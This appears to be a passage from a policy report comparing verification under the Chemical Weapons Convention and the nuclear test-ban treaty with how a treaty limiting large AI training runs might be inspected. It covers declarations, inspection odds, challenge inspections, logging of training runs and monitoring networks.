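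But electricity use is weak evidence of what the chips were doing. At 10^15 operations a second each, the 10,000 chips would reach the drafts' ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours if they worked perfectly. That would take around 0.4 gigawatt-hours, or 0.3 percent of the year's electricity. Nobody could see it in an annual total, and in a monthly one it would look like normal variation. Ansari notes that power readings alone can't separate AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

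Software that analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperating data centres. At that rate, it would misclassify about 50 of every 1,000 jobs. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

Chip sales are the most promising declarations to match between seller and buyer, because chips such as the H100 have serial numbers, unlike bulk chemicals such as triethanolamine. A secretariat could follow each chip from the factory to the data center, even if it was shipped in one year and arrived in the next. The treaty should copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for Schedule 1 chemicals, under which the seller and the buyer both give notice before a transfer. Smuggling would still be a problem. Ansari points out that today's export controls provide no means of detecting chips that reach a banned buyer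 through a third country. Billing records could be used immediately, since cloud companies already keep them, but they don't cover companies that own their machines or show when a customer has split one training run among several providers.

The convention's yearly declarations would be much too slow for training runs. A run in January 2027 would appear in a declaration due on 30 March 2028, when its model might already be obsolete. Both drafts from people close to MIRI sensibly require reports before a run starts. The yearly declaration would then list chips and buildings, and every member should have to file one, even those with nothing to declare.

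### When a few companies do most of the work

The OPCW tracks thousands of sites with mostly obscure owners. In AI, a handful of American and Chinese companies own most of the largest clusters, Nvidia designs most of the chips they use, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones. A secretariat could therefore assign a specialist to each big company and read every declaration closely. A late declaration would also matter more. When Belgium files a day late, the OPCW's knowledge of the world's chemical industry hardly changes, but if one large AI developer missed the deadline, a sizeable part of the world's training might be unaccounted for.

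Concentration also removes some of the independent records. Google designs its own AI chips, installs them in its own data centres and trains its own models on them. No outside buyer would file a declaration that the secretariat could check against Google's, so it would need figures from the factory that made the chips. National totals would also do less to conceal individual companies' figures. Britain had only one Schedule 3 filer in both 2023 and 2024, so a national total for that category would have been that one organisation's figure.

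Bargaining with AI companies would be harder than it was with chemical companies. Scheduled chemicals were a small part of most chemical companies' sales, and no single company could have defeated the treaty by refusing to help. For a company like OpenAI, large training runs are the core of the business. It could reasonably conclude that it would lose more from a limit than it would gain in reputation, and its engineers would know far more about the subject than the officials reading its forms. Governments would need its help to write a workable declaration, but they shouldn't let it decide which fields to leave out. Chip makers, utilities and companies that rent out computing power would be useful to governments because their records could show that a declaration is wrong.

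## Routine inspections of declared sites

A Yorkshire company with five tonnes of thiodiglycol has to file a declaration, but OPCW inspectors have no routine right to visit it, because for that chemical the right begins above ten tonnes a year. The convention sets a higher threshold for inspection than for declaration, so small users only have to declare and inspectors spend their time on larger sites. Routine inspections, unlike challenge inspections, don't require any suspicion of a violation.

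### What inspectors may do

The inspection rules are looser for more ordinary chemicals. Most entries below come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, but the Schedule 1 column follows the American table in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification, Duration and Frequency of Inspections* (2021).

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other chemical plants |
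|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly amount that opens a site to inspection | Any declared facility | Over 10 kg of BZ, 1 tonne of other listed toxic chemicals or 10 tonnes of listed precursors | Over 200 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Notice to the government | 24 hours before inspectors enter the country (72 for a first visit) | 48 hours before they reach the site | 120 hours before they reach the site | 120 hours before they reach the site |
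| Time on site | Set in the facility agreement | Up to 96 hours | Up to 24 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Facility agreement | Yes | Normally | Only if the state asks | Only if the state asks |

A facility agreement between the OPCW and the inspected state sets out how inspections of one site will work, including how often inspectors come and how thoroughly they look. The OPCW first inspects a new Schedule 2 site above the threshold within a year of its declaration. During that visit, inspectors assess the site's risk based on how toxic its chemicals are, how much of them it stores, and how easily it could start making and filling weapons. The OPCW and the state then have 90 days to conclude the agreement, so that they don't have to negotiate procedures at every visit.

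An inspection starts with a briefing of up to three hours by the plant's staff, which doesn't count towards the inspection's time limit. The inspectors then follow the chemical through the plant, from the tanks of raw material along the feed lines to the reactor, the storage area and the waste treatment. The convention lists only the "external aspect" of the reactor as open to inspection, which protects the owner's process. The inspectors can ask to see other parts of the site if something puzzles them. At Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants, they and the government must agree on the extent of that access.

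In all three industrial classes, inspectors look mainly for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin. At Schedule 2 sites, they also check that output matches the declaration and that nobody has diverted any of the chemical, so the company has to show them its records. If a plant began the year with 20 tonnes of a precursor, bought 100, used 85 and has 30 left, the inspectors will ask where the other five tonnes went. In the other two classes, which are less regulated, they see records only if both sides agree that it would help.

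Chemical samples could provide stronger evidence, because traces of a nerve agent can survive in seals and waste after workers have cleaned the equipment. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors "shall" take samples at Schedule 2 sites, but in practice they rarely do. The secretariat planned and completed six sampling missions in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). It inspected 49 Schedule 2 sites that year, so at least 43 of those visits relied on what inspectors saw, read and heard.

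### How the OPCW picks a site

For Schedule 2 sites, the secretariat decides how often to return based on the risk, and it must time visits so that the company can't predict them. For Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants, a computer selects sites in a weighted random draw. One weight spreads inspections fairly across the world's regions, and another reflects what the secretariat knows about each site. For other chemical plants, the Chemical Weapons Convention adds a third weight for proposals by member states, on a basis that the members must agree on.

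Schedule 3 sites and other plants can each receive at most two routine inspections a year. Each country also has a combined limit for these sites of three inspections a year plus one for every twenty sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with ten sites could therefore receive three inspections a year, or about one for every three sites, while a country with 1,000 sites could receive 20, or one for every fifty.

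For years the norm was 241 industrial inspections a year, which Fernando Arias, then Director-General, traced to a 2014 Conference decision. The OPCW did fewer during the pandemic and planned 200 for both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 inspections took place in 39 countries, about half of those with declared sites. The OPCW's budget decision (2025) approves 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. India told the Conference in its statement *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025) that members should see 241 as a restoration, not an increase.

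Both figures are plans. By 10 March 2026 the secretariat had completed 45 of the year's inspections, slightly ahead of an even pace. But the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) warned that travel costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might keep it from finishing the programme. Members then paid late, and in November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior Matter, said that about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, was missing and that all divisions had been asked to pause operations from 1 December, according to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026). She said the pause would allow a review of the plans for 2027, so the return to 241 is in doubt too.

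### The odds of a visit

The yearly chance of inspection in the table is the number of inspections in 2025 divided by the number of sites that members had declared at the end of 2024. The last column assumes that this chance stays the same and that each year's choice is independent of the one before. If a site's yearly chance is *p*, its chance of at least one visit in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10.

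| Class | Declared sites | Inspections in 2025 | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 99% |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 49 | 11% | 68% |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 10 | 2.5% | 22% |
| Other chemical plants | 4,617 | 130 | 2.8% | 25% |
| All | 5,502 | 200 | 3.6% | 31% |

At 241 inspections a year, the average chance for all sites would be 4.4 percent in one year and 36 percent in ten.

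These figures understate the odds for sites that are large enough to inspect, because the declared total includes some that are too small. This matters most for Schedule 2, where the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. If only half of the 457 sites were above the inspection threshold, each of those would have a 21 percent chance of inspection in one year and a 91 percent chance over ten years.

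The weights and limits also make the odds of inspection uneven, and sites in countries with large chemical industries generally face lower odds. In a country with 1,000 Schedule 3 sites and other plants, the average site's chance of inspection can't exceed 2 percent a year, or 18 percent in ten years. In a country with ten, it can reach 30 percent a year. The country limit keeps big producers from having to host very large numbers of inspections, which probably made the treaty easier for them to accept.

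### What such odds can deter

Suppose a government secretly made a chemical weapon at one of the other chemical plants for three years. The chance of a routine inspection in that time would be about 8 percent, and the inspectors, who give five days' notice and have 24 hours on site, might still miss the evidence. That risk is unlikely to deter a government that badly wants the weapon. Routine inspections work better against a large programme than a small one, because if the government used ten such plants for three years, the chance that inspectors would visit at least one would be about 58 percent.

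The random draw also helps, because a site can be selected again the year after an inspection. If inspectors visited every plant in turn, a plant that had just been inspected would not be inspected again for decades.

A company has more reason for caution than a government, because its managers could go to prison if it is caught and it gains little from breaking the rules. Routine inspections also make honest declarations more accurate, which may be their most regular benefit. But a government that planned to cheat would probably use an undeclared site, and the draw for inspections never includes those.

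### Are inspectors visiting the right plants?

Almost two-thirds of the 2025 inspections went to other chemical plants, which the convention treats as the least dangerous class. These plants receive so many inspections because there are so many of them, and some could switch to making poisons. A declared Schedule 2 site, which handles listed chemicals, was still nearly four times as likely to be inspected as one of these plants.

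The opposite criticism is that the lists of chemicals direct inspectors toward past threats. *Looking ahead*, an unsigned blog post, argues that negotiators drew up these lists, the Schedules, with twentieth-century weapons in mind. Because changing them would be politically difficult, it proposes that the OPCW pay more attention to unlisted chemicals and use AI to direct inspections to the highest-risk sites.

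In November 2025, Arias pointed out that members must declare their riot control agents but don't have to accept regular inspections of them. The OPCW therefore can't verify that members use these chemicals only to control riots. He also warned that new technology lets people make toxic chemicals that no inspector checks, and he urged members to treat the matter as a priority.

Choosing inspection sites by risk is sensible, but software can't supply information that members don't report. The other chemical plants don't have to name what they make, so two in the same tonnage range can look much alike in their declarations even if one runs a single process all year and the other can change products in a week. Asking each plant for its main product and type of equipment would probably improve site selection more than a better algorithm would.

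The next Review Conference, in 2028, could take this up. In October 2026 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* called for members to strengthen and update verification, including at that conference. But neither of the last two Review Conferences, in 2018 and 2023, could agree on a final declaration, largely because of disputes over Syria, as Walker notes in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation*. Syria's new government is now cooperating and has regained its rights, but the dispute with Russia remains.

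Some changes don't need a successful conference. The convention lets the members decide how to divide inspections between plants that handle phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine and the rest. Where they haven't decided, the secretariat divides them using its own expertise, so the Director-General could, without a vote, send more inspectors to the plants whose chemistry is closest to that of nerve agents. Raising the country limit or adding fields to the declaration would require the members to change the Verification Annex.

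### Visiting a data centre

An AI inspectorate would have far fewer sites to visit than the OPCW. Suppose a treaty covered 300 large data centres and its inspectors made 200 visits a year, as the OPCW did in 2025. If they chose sites at random each year and visited none twice in the same year, each site would have a 67 percent chance of being inspected within one year and an 89 percent chance within two. With 1,200 visits a year, inspectors could see every site once a quarter.

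However, more visits would not solve the main problem: a finished computation leaves no residue in the chips. With five days' notice, a site with 10,000 H100s could complete four training runs at the drafts' ban threshold, copy the models elsewhere and delete the files. Inspectors could then count the chips and check their serial numbers, but they would learn almost nothing about what the chips had done the week before.

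The operator would therefore have to keep records during the work, in a form that it couldn't secretly change. It could use a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. If the operator sent the secretariat a hash as soon as it created each file, it could keep the file secret but couldn't replace it later without detection.

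| What the operator would log | When | What inspectors could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and position of every chip | On installation | Scan a random sample of the racks |
| Each large job, with its customer, purpose and chips | Before it starts and when it ends | Compare it with power and billing records |
| Hashes of the code and the training data | Before the job starts | Check that the files on show are the ones used |
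| Hashes of saved copies of the model | Every few hours of training | Repeat the work between two copies |
| Busy and idle hours of every chip | Continuously | Look for hours that no job explains |

Repeating part of the training is the closest equivalent to taking a chemical sample. The inspectors would choose two successive saved copies of the model, load the earlier one on a computer they trusted, and train it with the logged code and data. If the log was accurate, the result should be very close to the later copy. It might not match exactly because of small rounding differences between machines, so the rules would have to set an acceptable margin of difference.

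This test can show that a logged run is real, but not that there was no other run. Inspectors could look for a hidden run by balancing chip-hours, as they would balance tonnes in a chemical plant. But yearly totals would help as little here as they do with electricity, because ordinary repairs and idle time could easily hide a run at the ban threshold.

Records made by the chips themselves would be better. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips occasionally store a trace of the model they are training, so that inspectors could examine a random sample of chips. If a hidden run had used 1,000 of the 10,000 chips, inspectors who checked 44 would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one that took part. If it had used only 100, they would have to check about 450 for the same chance, but a run that small would need almost four months to reach the ban threshold.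 The method requires chips whose records the owner can't erase or falsify, and governments would have to get chip makers to build them.

Governments may not accept such close inspection. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the verification rules of 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100. The START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union scored highest, at 59, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The researchers expect oversight of advanced AI to rely on reports and triggers for further checks, because deep access to systems and training data is harder to carry out and to justify. The scores are only a rough guide because they depend on weights the researchers chose, but the highest mostly went to agreements between two rivals with equal reason to demand inspections, which is encouraging for a deal between the United States and China.

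A facility agreement would be more useful for a data centre than for most chemical plants, because the two sides would have to settle in advance which logs exist and who controls the computer that repeats the work. It should also require the operator to keep the saved copies for longer than the average gap between visits. With 300 sites and 200 visits a year, that gap would be 18 months, so keeping them for three years would be reasonable. The operator should have to stop all deletion as soon as notice of an inspection arrives, because otherwise the notice period would mainly help operators with something to hide.

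## Inspections on suspicion

Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. If a member suspects a violation elsewhere, both treaties let it request an inspection of another member's territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention calls this a challenge inspection, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty calls it an on-site inspection. No OPCW member has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect, and on-site inspections cannot begin until the test ban enters into force.

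### Two timetables

The basic rules are in Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* page. The same site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the detailed timetable. The test ban's rules are in the CTBTO's treaty booklet (2023) and the protocol attached to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998).

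| | Chemical challenge inspection | Test-ban on-site inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for the request | All appropriate information behind the concern | Data from the monitoring network, or from lawful national means such as satellites |
| Council's part | It goes ahead unless 31 of 41 members vote to stop it within 12 hours | It fails unless 30 of 51 members approve it within 96 hours |
| Notice to the suspect | At least 12 hours before the team lands | Request passed on within 6 hours; 24 hours' notice of the landing |
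| Team lands | As soon as possible | Within 6 days of the request |
| Team reaches the site | Within 36 hours of landing (24 at a declared site) | Within 36 hours of landing |
| Work begins | Outside the fence at once; inside within 108 hours of landing | Within 72 hours of landing, but mostly outdoors for up to 28 days after approval |
| Area | No fixed maximum; the requester draws the boundary | Up to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres across |
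| Length | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | 60 days from approval, plus up to 70 more |
| Reports | Preliminary 72 hours after the team's return; draft after 20 days, final after 30 | Progress report within 25 days of approval |

An OPCW inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it, while a test-ban inspection needs the council's approval. Diplomats call these the red-light and green-light rules. The 30 votes required for approval were a compromise in 1996 between the United States, which wanted a lower threshold, and China, which wanted two-thirds. At the OPCW, an inspection goes ahead if 11 council members decline to vote against it, whereas 22 members of the test-ban council could block one by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote in either case.

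Whether inspections go ahead by default would matter even more on a council of two, such as the council of the United States and China that Scher and colleagues propose for AI. Either country could block an inspection of itself if inspections needed the council's approval, but not if they went ahead unless both countries agreed to stop them.

The chemical rules could also let a suspect country learn of an inspection early. The request goes to the whole council at once and names the country and the type of site, although the requester can withhold the exact location until shortly before the 12-hour notice. A council member friendly to the suspect could warn it before that notice.

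The test-ban timetable is slower partly because evidence of a nuclear test lasts longer. Operators can flush a chemical plant's pipes in hours, but an underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity, broken rock, aftershocks and radioactive gas that may seep upwards for weeks. The gas includes xenon-133, which has a half-life of about five days, and argon-37, which has a half-life of 35 days. About 30 percent of the argon-37 is left after 60 days.

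The inspectors start with flights, radiation measurements, soil samples and aftershock sensors. They can use ground-penetrating radar and active seismic surveys only if the council lets the inspection continue after their progress report, and drilling needs a separate vote by a majority of the council. The inspection area is large because seismometers can locate an explosion only approximately. But it has to be in one piece, and the treaty would also not allow a strip one kilometre wide and a thousand long, an example from the Federation of American Scientists' *On-Site Inspections*.

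On-site inspections would be most useful for explosions below 500 tonnes, which the monitoring network can miss. But a request must be based on technical data, so a defector's story would not be enough by itself. To request an inspection after a very small test, a government would probably need its own satellites or sensors, which few have.

### How managed access works

An inspected state has secrets unrelated to the accusation. Managed access lets the state hide them, but the state must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

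Suppose inspectors suspect that an army depot with 100 bunkers holds nerve-agent shells. The depot also stores secret missile guidance units. The army may cover those units, remove papers, switch off screens and limit laboratory tests to detecting listed chemicals or their breakdown products. It may also let the inspectors choose 20 bunkers to open rather than all 100. The inspectors would have about a 90 percent chance of choosing at least one bunker with shells if ten held them, but only a 20 percent chance if one did. If a covered object is the size of a shell, the army might lift part of the cover to show that it is something else.

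Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspectors' report must say how much access they had, so a host that covers everything takes a risk. The test ban gives the host more control, including the final say on access. The host can declare up to 50 square kilometres off limits, which is 5 percent of the largest area an inspection can cover, in zones of at most four square kilometres each. The inspectors can set up equipment along the edge of each zone, and they can ask to send a few people in if they can show that the work can't be done from outside.

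The convention's list of protective measures includes covering computers and logging them off. These measures are sensible at an arms depot but would hide the evidence in a data centre. An AI treaty would have to require that the machines stay on and job records stay readable, while letting the operator hide the contents of the jobs.

### The rehearsal in Namibia

The CTBTO held its latest large rehearsal of an on-site inspection in Namibia, scheduled for 10 October to 20 November 2026 (CTBTO, 2025). The earlier large rehearsals were in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. In Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), the CTBTO's inspection director, Oleg Rozhkov, called the Namibia rehearsal the organization's first big exercise in Africa.

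Floyd told Chernenko that the exercise was meant to test new technology, practise the procedures and judge how ready the organization is for a real inspection. About 250 people from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. An international team wrote the scenario and planted physical evidence in the desert, but used no nuclear material. One group played the inspectors, another the inspected state and a third the countries that had asked for the inspection. In *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*, Summers and Bramnik planned an area close to the treaty's limit of 1,000 square kilometres and a support centre in Vienna. The practice run in Hungary in 2024 covered 382 square kilometres, with 40 stand-in inspectors and nearly 100 tonnes of equipment, according to Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024).

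The CTBTO's inspection exercise in Jordan used 150 tonnes of equipment and took four years to prepare, according to IPS's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). Moving that much equipment may be the hardest part of a real inspection, since the team has to land within six days of the request. A later paper on the first two exercises recommended better logistics and data integration, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

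After the exercise in Jordan, Lassina Zerbo, then the Executive Secretary, said it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion from the organization. The exercise could not show that, because its planners had hidden the evidence and the inspectors knew there was a scenario to solve. According to CTBTO, Rozhkov said before the Namibia exercise that it should highlight areas for improvement. The public statements made before and during that exercise covered its aims but not its findings. The most useful result would be a list of what the inspectors missed. No exercise with a willing host can test the two biggest obstacles, which are winning 30 votes and working in a country that wants the inspectors to fail.

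### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

American officials have repeatedly accused other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of violating it, and Cuba has accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay, but neither country has asked for a challenge inspection.

One reason is fear of retaliation. A government that requested an inspection of a rival's military base could face a request to inspect one of its own bases the next day, and it would need 31 votes to stop it. The red-light rule was meant to make inspections easy to get, but it also makes the first request riskier for the country that files it. The United States has more to lose from such an exchange than most countries because it has many sensitive sites.

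Governments also fear that an inspection they request will find nothing. Inspectors have 84 hours and may not see everything, and the suspected state would present a clean report as proof of innocence. The OPCW's council must then consider whether the requester abused its right and should pay some of the costs. Under the test-ban treaty, if the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can also suspend the requester's right to ask for inspections and bar it from serving on the council for a time, as well as charge it for the preparations. A request may also reveal an intelligence source, since the requester has to explain its concern.

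The record in Iraq makes that fear reasonable. Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist who inspected Iraq's chemical and biological programmes for the UN, writes in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that Western intelligence services wanted Saddam Hussein gone and fed the inspectors endless stories of violations. In 2005 an American commission found that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons before the invasion. But the UN inspectors could never guarantee that Iraq had no weapons left, even after eight years of work backed by the threat of air strikes. A challenge inspection lasting three and a half days could rarely prove a country innocent either. Sellström adds that many people outside the West see the inspection bodies as instruments of Western control, which makes it harder for a Western government to make an accusation.

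Challenge inspections also go unused when the violator has a great-power patron, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* The patron can do little at the OPCW to stop an inspection, but it can block the action that should follow. Russia could veto any Security Council action against Syria, so an accuser could get an inspection and still gain little.

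Syria was the obvious place to try a challenge inspection. A week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019), a law journal article, argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead. The argument has merit, particularly for the research centre at Barzah, one of the targets, where OPCW inspectors had been in 2017 and reported no sign of banned work. But an inspection would have depended on Syrian and Russian forces for access and safety. An OPCW fact-finding team already on its way to Damascus at the time of the bombing took another week to get into Douma.

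Members also have less drastic options than an inspection on suspicion. Any member can ask another for an explanation, which is due within ten days. The council can also ask for one and have a group of experts study the reply. In October 2021, 45 members used the ten-day rule to question Russia about the poisoning of Navalny, and Russia responded mostly with questions of its own. The United States said publicly in 2019 that Myanmar might still have chemical weapons from the 1980s, and pursued the matter through direct talks. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain invited OPCW experts to take samples on its territory.

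These softer tools probably explain why members have not requested inspections of small or cooperative states. They are a weaker explanation for the lack of a request against Russia, whose answers satisfied few of its critics. The risk of retaliation and the small chance of finding a well-hidden programme seem more important there.

### Does an unused right still deter?

A rough calculation suggests that the threat of a challenge inspection doesn't deter much. If five members a year have given others serious grounds for suspicion since 1997, there have been 145 occasions to request an inspection. Nobody has requested one. If each occasion had carried a 2 percent chance of a request, the probability of seeing none would be about 5 percent. A government that planned to cheat could therefore reasonably put its yearly risk of a challenge below 2 percent. The average plant in the OPCW's lowest-priority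 class is more likely than that to get a routine inspection in a given year.

The past may understate the risk of inspection for a large programme, however. Governments might request an inspection despite the threat of retaliation if they believed that a neighbour was filling thousands of shells, which would take years and involve many people. The right to inspect anywhere also prevents a cheat from using a site, such as a military base, that would otherwise be legally out of reach. The right therefore probably has some effect on large programmes, but very little on small ones or on states whose friends would protect them afterwards.

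The longer the right to request an inspection goes unused, the more dramatic the first request would look. Some officials and analysts warned years ago that the right would lose its credibility. American and Russian negotiators avoided this problem in the New START treaty, which allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year and required no accusation. An AI treaty could give every member, or at least the largest ones, a small yearly quota of such inspections. If a government used its quota every year, its requests would be less likely to look hostile.

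### A secret training run on both timetables

Suppose that country B starts a month-long training run on 10,000 H100 chips in an undeclared building. At full speed the run would reach 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, 26 times the ban threshold in the drafts from people close to MIRI. Country A sees new cooling equipment and a new power line in satellite photographs and requests an inspection on day 10. Suppose also that a team under the chemical rules lands two days later, while one under the test-ban rules takes the full six days it is allowed to arrive. The last column is an estimate, because nobody has run such an inspection.

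| Day of the run | Chemical rules | Test-ban rules | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A files its request; the council has 12 hours to stop it | A files its request; B hears within 6 hours | Everything: the run itself, saved copies of the model, logs |
| 11.5 | B gets its notice | B is preparing an explanation | B can stop the run and start deleting |
| 13.5 | Team at the fence | Council has half a day left to vote | Heat and power use, which show that chips are working but not on what |
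| 16.5 | Team inside by now | Team landed half a day ago | Chips, cabling and any files B failed to erase |
| 20 | Inspection ends | Team at work outdoors since day 19 at the latest | The same |
| 30 | Planned end of the run | Outdoors, waiting for the council | The same, if B has not moved the chips |
| 42 | Draft report sent on day 40 | Team can ask to enter the building by now | The building, the utility's meter readings and staff who may talk |

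Under the chemical timetable, inspectors would get inside while the run should still be going. However, B would have up to 120 hours between the notice and their entry, far more than it needs to hide the model. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes each. B could send that over a fast line in half an hour. Somebody could also carry it out on a drive in a pocket, because the convention does not let inspectors search people or private cars leaving the site.

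The chips are much harder to remove. Installed in servers of eight, 10,000 of them weigh roughly 160 tonnes. Within 12 hours of the team's landing, B has to start recording every vehicle that leaves, so it would have about a day to get the lorries out unrecorded. In this example the chips are enough to prove a violation, even if the inspectors never learn what the cluster had trained, because the drafts ban unmonitored clusters far smaller than this one.

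A hidden run inside a declared data centre would be much harder to prove, because the chips there are legal. Under the chemical rules, inspectors could be inside a declared industrial site within 27 hours of landing, or 39 hours after notice was given if the notice was the minimum 12 hours. That would still be too late unless the site kept records that the operator could not alter. If A first asked B for an explanation, B would have ten days to answer under the convention, which is a third of the run.

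The test-ban rules would fail in both cases. They keep inspectors out of most buildings until the council has let the inspection continue, which could be 12 days after the run ended. Even then, the team would have to show that it needed to go in, and B could refuse in exceptional cases. Those rules suit an explosion under a desert, but a training run happens inside a building and the owner can stop it at once. An AI treaty would do better with the chemical treaty's council rule and entry within hours. The AI treaty's ban on deleting files after notice should also apply to undeclared sites.

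### Inspections without an accuser

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in data on computing should trigger inspections automatically. No government would have to accuse another, so none would risk retaliation or expose its spies, and a suspected state's powerful ally would have no request to oppose.

The obvious difficulty is false alarms. If an agency checked 300 declared data centres every month and its software wrongly flagged 1 percent of the readings, it would get 36 false alarms a year. With one real violation a year and an 80 percent chance of catching it, only about one alarm in 46 would be genuine. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, there would be 180 false alarms a year, and about one alarm in 226 would be genuine.

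An inspectorate that made 200 visits a year could absorb 36 more to check alarms, particularly if each took a day or two. Nearly all the alarms would have innocent causes, so a visit would carry little stigma, and stigma is a large part of why challenge inspections are so hard to request. At 180 alarms a year, though, the inspectors would have little time for anything else, and operators would have good reason to complain.

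The CTBT's negotiators decided against automatic inspections, even though they had better data than an AI agency is likely to have. The data centre in Vienna filters out events that look like earthquakes or mining blasts, but a government still has to judge an event and request an inspection. That was probably right for nuclear tests. The network records tens of thousands of events a year, and an inspection can occupy 40 people for two months, so even a tiny rate of false alarms would be too great a burden. A false alarm is much less burdensome when the inspection is a short visit to an AI data centre that already expects inspectors.

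Automatic triggers have a more serious limit: they depend on data from sites that report, and Country B's secret building would not be one of them. Electricity figures or chips missing from the sales records might still raise an alarm, but it would often point to a region rather than a building. Operators could also learn the thresholds and keep their runs just below them, so the agency would need to keep some of its criteria secret and add random visits. Governments would argue about the software instead of individual inspections, since whoever sets the threshold decides how many visits each country gets.

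An automatic trigger would work best at declared sites, in two steps. An alarm would first require the operator to preserve its records and explain the reading within 48 hours, the time the test ban treaty allows for answering another member's question. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, inspectors would go in unless three-quarters of the council voted to stop them. For undeclared sites, governments would still have to rely on their own intelligence and request inspections openly, and a yearly quota would make that easier.

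## A shared monitoring network and who gets its data

Governments without satellites or sensors of their own can still watch for nuclear tests because CTBT signatories share a network of monitoring stations. If a country sets off a nuclear device, stations in other countries record it, and every signatory can examine the recordings.

### Four technologies

When complete, the International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. At the end of 2025, 293 stations and 14 laboratories were certified as meeting the technical standards, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The last column of the table, taken from CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), gives the share of expected data that certified stations delivered in 2024.

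| Type | What it picks up | Planned | Certified | Data delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Shock waves in the ground, reported continuously | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic | Shock waves in the ground, reported on request | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at 40 stations, gases | 80 | 73 | 96% for particles, 87% for gases |
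| Laboratories | Radioactivity in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 | – |

Eleven hydroacoustic stations are enough for all the oceans because sound travels thousands of kilometres through deep water. The gas detectors are further behind, with 26 of the planned 40 certified. They matter because the rock around an underground explosion traps most radioactive particles, while xenon, which hardly reacts with anything, can seep out through cracks.

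### Who owns a station and who pays

According to the CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*, the host state owns and operates a monitoring station but has to follow the CTBTO's rules. In Thailand, for example, the Hydrographic Department runs the primary seismic station at Chiang Mai. The CTBTO tries to sign a facility agreement with each host, covering access for CTBTO staff and duty-free import of equipment, but only 42 of the 89 host states have one in force. Thailand, China and the United States don't, but their stations still operate, and the CTBTO certified a new Chinese infrasound station in 2025.

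The CTBTO pays to run most types of station, usually through a contract with the local operator. If a host pays to build or upgrade a station itself, the treaty lets it deduct the cost from its dues. The deduction can't exceed half of the host's dues in any one year, but the host can spread it over several years.

Host countries pay to run the auxiliary seismic stations, and the CTBTO covers only the cost of authenticating and sending the data. This works well where a station belongs to a national earthquake network that needs it anyway. Stations in poorer countries without such a network have broken down, and the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have paid for repairs. Two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan came back into service in 2025. If an AI treaty made poorer members buy and maintain their own monitoring equipment, similar failures could follow.

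### From a tremor to a bulletin

Suppose a country explodes a nuclear device underground. The fastest seismic waves, called P-waves, travel at about eight kilometres a second near the top of the Earth's mantle. A station 800 kilometres away records them after about 100 seconds, and one 1,600 kilometres away after about 200. The stations send their recordings by satellite, cable or mobile network to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where software uses the differences in arrival time to work out where the waves began.

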